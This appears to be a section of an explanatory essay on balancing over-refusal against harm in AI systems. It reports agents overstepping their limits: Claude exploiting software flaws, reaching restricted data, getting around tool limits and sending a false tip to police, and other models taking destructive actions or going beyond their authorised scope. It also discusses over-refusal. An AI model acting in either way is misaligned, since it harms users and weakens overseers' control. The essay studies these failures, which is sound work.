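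But 0.6 is far too low for instructions that could help someone build a weapon. The reward can't fall below zero, so a catastrophic answer earns no less reward than a useless one. Any further caution has to come from a policy that counts doubtful answers as violations, or from safeguards outside the model.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 with o3. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

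| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The controlled test is the better evidence, because GPT-5 is also more capable than o3. Unsafe answers became less harmful as well. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled test, however, the new training made the model slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

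These results suggest that a developer can sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. But the evidence on over-refusal is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers. In the automated grading of the controlled test, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for benign ones. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so a model can raise its score a lot just by declining more constructively.

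### Firm rules and judgement

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also says that refusing is not automatically safe, because failing to help usually has drawbacks, even if it is sometimes justified. Most of the document explains considerations for Claude to weigh, because fixed rules may not cover every situation. Anthropic compares this to trusting "experienced senior professionals" rather than giving them a checklist.

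The constitution sets hard constraints on a few especially dangerous activities, and no argument or instruction can override them. They apply when Claude would clearly be doing something forbidden or thinks it quite likely that it would be. In less certain cases, Claude uses its judgement. This is closer to a chance constraint than to robust planning, which would exclude an action if any plausible reading of the rules forbade it. The hard constraints limit only what Claude itself does, so it can always satisfy all of them at once by declining.

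Because a model can't see who is asking, the constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with the answer. Unlike a plain chance constraint, this approach considers the severity of harm as well as its probability.

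A document like Anthropic's constitution states an aim that the model's behaviour may fall short of. Four months after Anthropic published it, *RefusalBench* measured Opus 4.7's refusals of benign biology prompts.

### Working around restrictions

The opposite error has become more visible as models act on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited software flaws, submitted forms it shouldn't have, reached restricted data or got around the limits of its own tools. The company says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. In most of them, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which the company calls persistence.

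Unlike the agent on the map, which has no evidence about cell c, an agent that runs into an access restriction has fairly good evidence that somebody doesn't want it to go further. Better inference won't help if the agent treats the restriction as an obstacle to overcome. Training may encourage this. A model that earns reward by exploiting a loophole can learn that workarounds succeed and try them elsewhere, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026).

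One case does look like a problem of missing rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages, and it sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. Its instructions, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They didn't prohibit submitting forms. A model that treats such a list as complete is using a minimal constraint, which allows everything not listed. Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures, but ambiguous tasks come up every day in ordinary use, so it also relies on training and classifiers.

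Agents can also be wrong about their surroundings. In the four most serious incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines, the models were falsely told as part of the evaluation that they were in a simulation without internet access.

How often researchers find agents overstepping depends heavily on which situations they examine. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million, circumvented a restriction. In coding tests that supplied the start of the model's output, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. The low figure is weak evidence about such situations, just as 300 safe trips along route B are weak evidence about c.

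Several benchmarks from late 2026 test whether agents stay within their authority when no attacker is involved. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) examines whether they keep to limits that a user states in plain language and no software enforces. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) cites that benchmark as evidence that agents exceed the authority people delegate to them. It studies agents that share a system, where the software may let one agent change another's work although nobody has authorised it to. A learner that took the absence of a technical barrier as permission would wrongly conclude that it was authorised to make such changes.

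*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) contains 648 tasks, each with a slow but permitted way to finish and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Agents face the same choice as between routes A and B, so any violation is avoidable. The tasks don't test what agents do when every remaining option might be forbidden, as when route B closes.

Language models can stop following even an explicit limit during a long task. *Beyond Automation* (2026) observed security testers working with language models on systems the testers had permission to test. The models didn't consistently stay within the scope they were given at the start. In one session, a model suggested a target outside the scope and the tester selected it. The model treated the selection as authorisation and continued even after recognising that the target wasn't on the original list.

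### Asking before acting

*AgentAbstain* (2026) sets out when an agent that isn't sure what it may do should ask. "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing, so an agent that silently picks one fails the test. If two instructions contradict each other, the agent should point this out instead of dropping one of them. Before an irreversible action with serious consequences, it can ask for confirmation, decline, or do only the safe parts of the task, which is the agent's version of a safe completion.

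Whether an agent asks the user for clarification depends partly on what its tools reveal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested agents on requests such as cancelling a reservation when two reservations match the name. They prove that if a search returns the same result for one match as for two, any agent will act without asking equally often in both cases. A better search tool can remove this limit, which holds however capable the model is.

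When search results showed a second match only as a count, most of 36 earlier agents went ahead with the record they could see. Most stopped when the results listed both records. A count alone stopped agents more often when it contradicted something the user had said. For example, if the user called a folder empty, a count of one item stopped agents about as often as a full listing did.

The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and then never acted on the request. Not acting was right because both records fit the request. Opening the second record was a harmless way to find out more, like reading a sign at the entrance to c. Newer models have clearly improved on this kind of ambiguity, but the result doesn't show how often they hesitate over unambiguous requests.

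Prompting can help too. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) let agents quit a task and told them when to do so. The instructions, which amount to robust planning in plain words, tell an agent to quit if every possible next action might have negative consequences, or if it knows too little to judge. The agent should continue if another action is definitely safe, or if it can safely gather more information first. Across 12 models, the instructions raised safety by an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

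Taken literally, the instructions should have stopped the agents from doing almost anything, since hardly any action is certain to have no bad consequences. The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the models interpreted them more loosely. That worked well in these tests, but it means the wording doesn't determine how cautious an agent will be.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has agents estimate their uncertainty and use the estimate to decide when to ask for clarification, which is closer to the explicit uncertainty of a Bayesian learner. The estimates would need the same calibration checks as a learned posterior, because an agent that is wrong but confident won't ask.

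Tests made up mainly of risky or ambiguous tasks can also hide the drawbacks of asking. Suppose 1 task in 100 is ambiguous, and an agent asks about every ambiguous task and 5% of the clear ones. About 83% of its questions are then unnecessary. A user who gets used to this may start approving requests without reading them, and the agent will treat each approval as permission.
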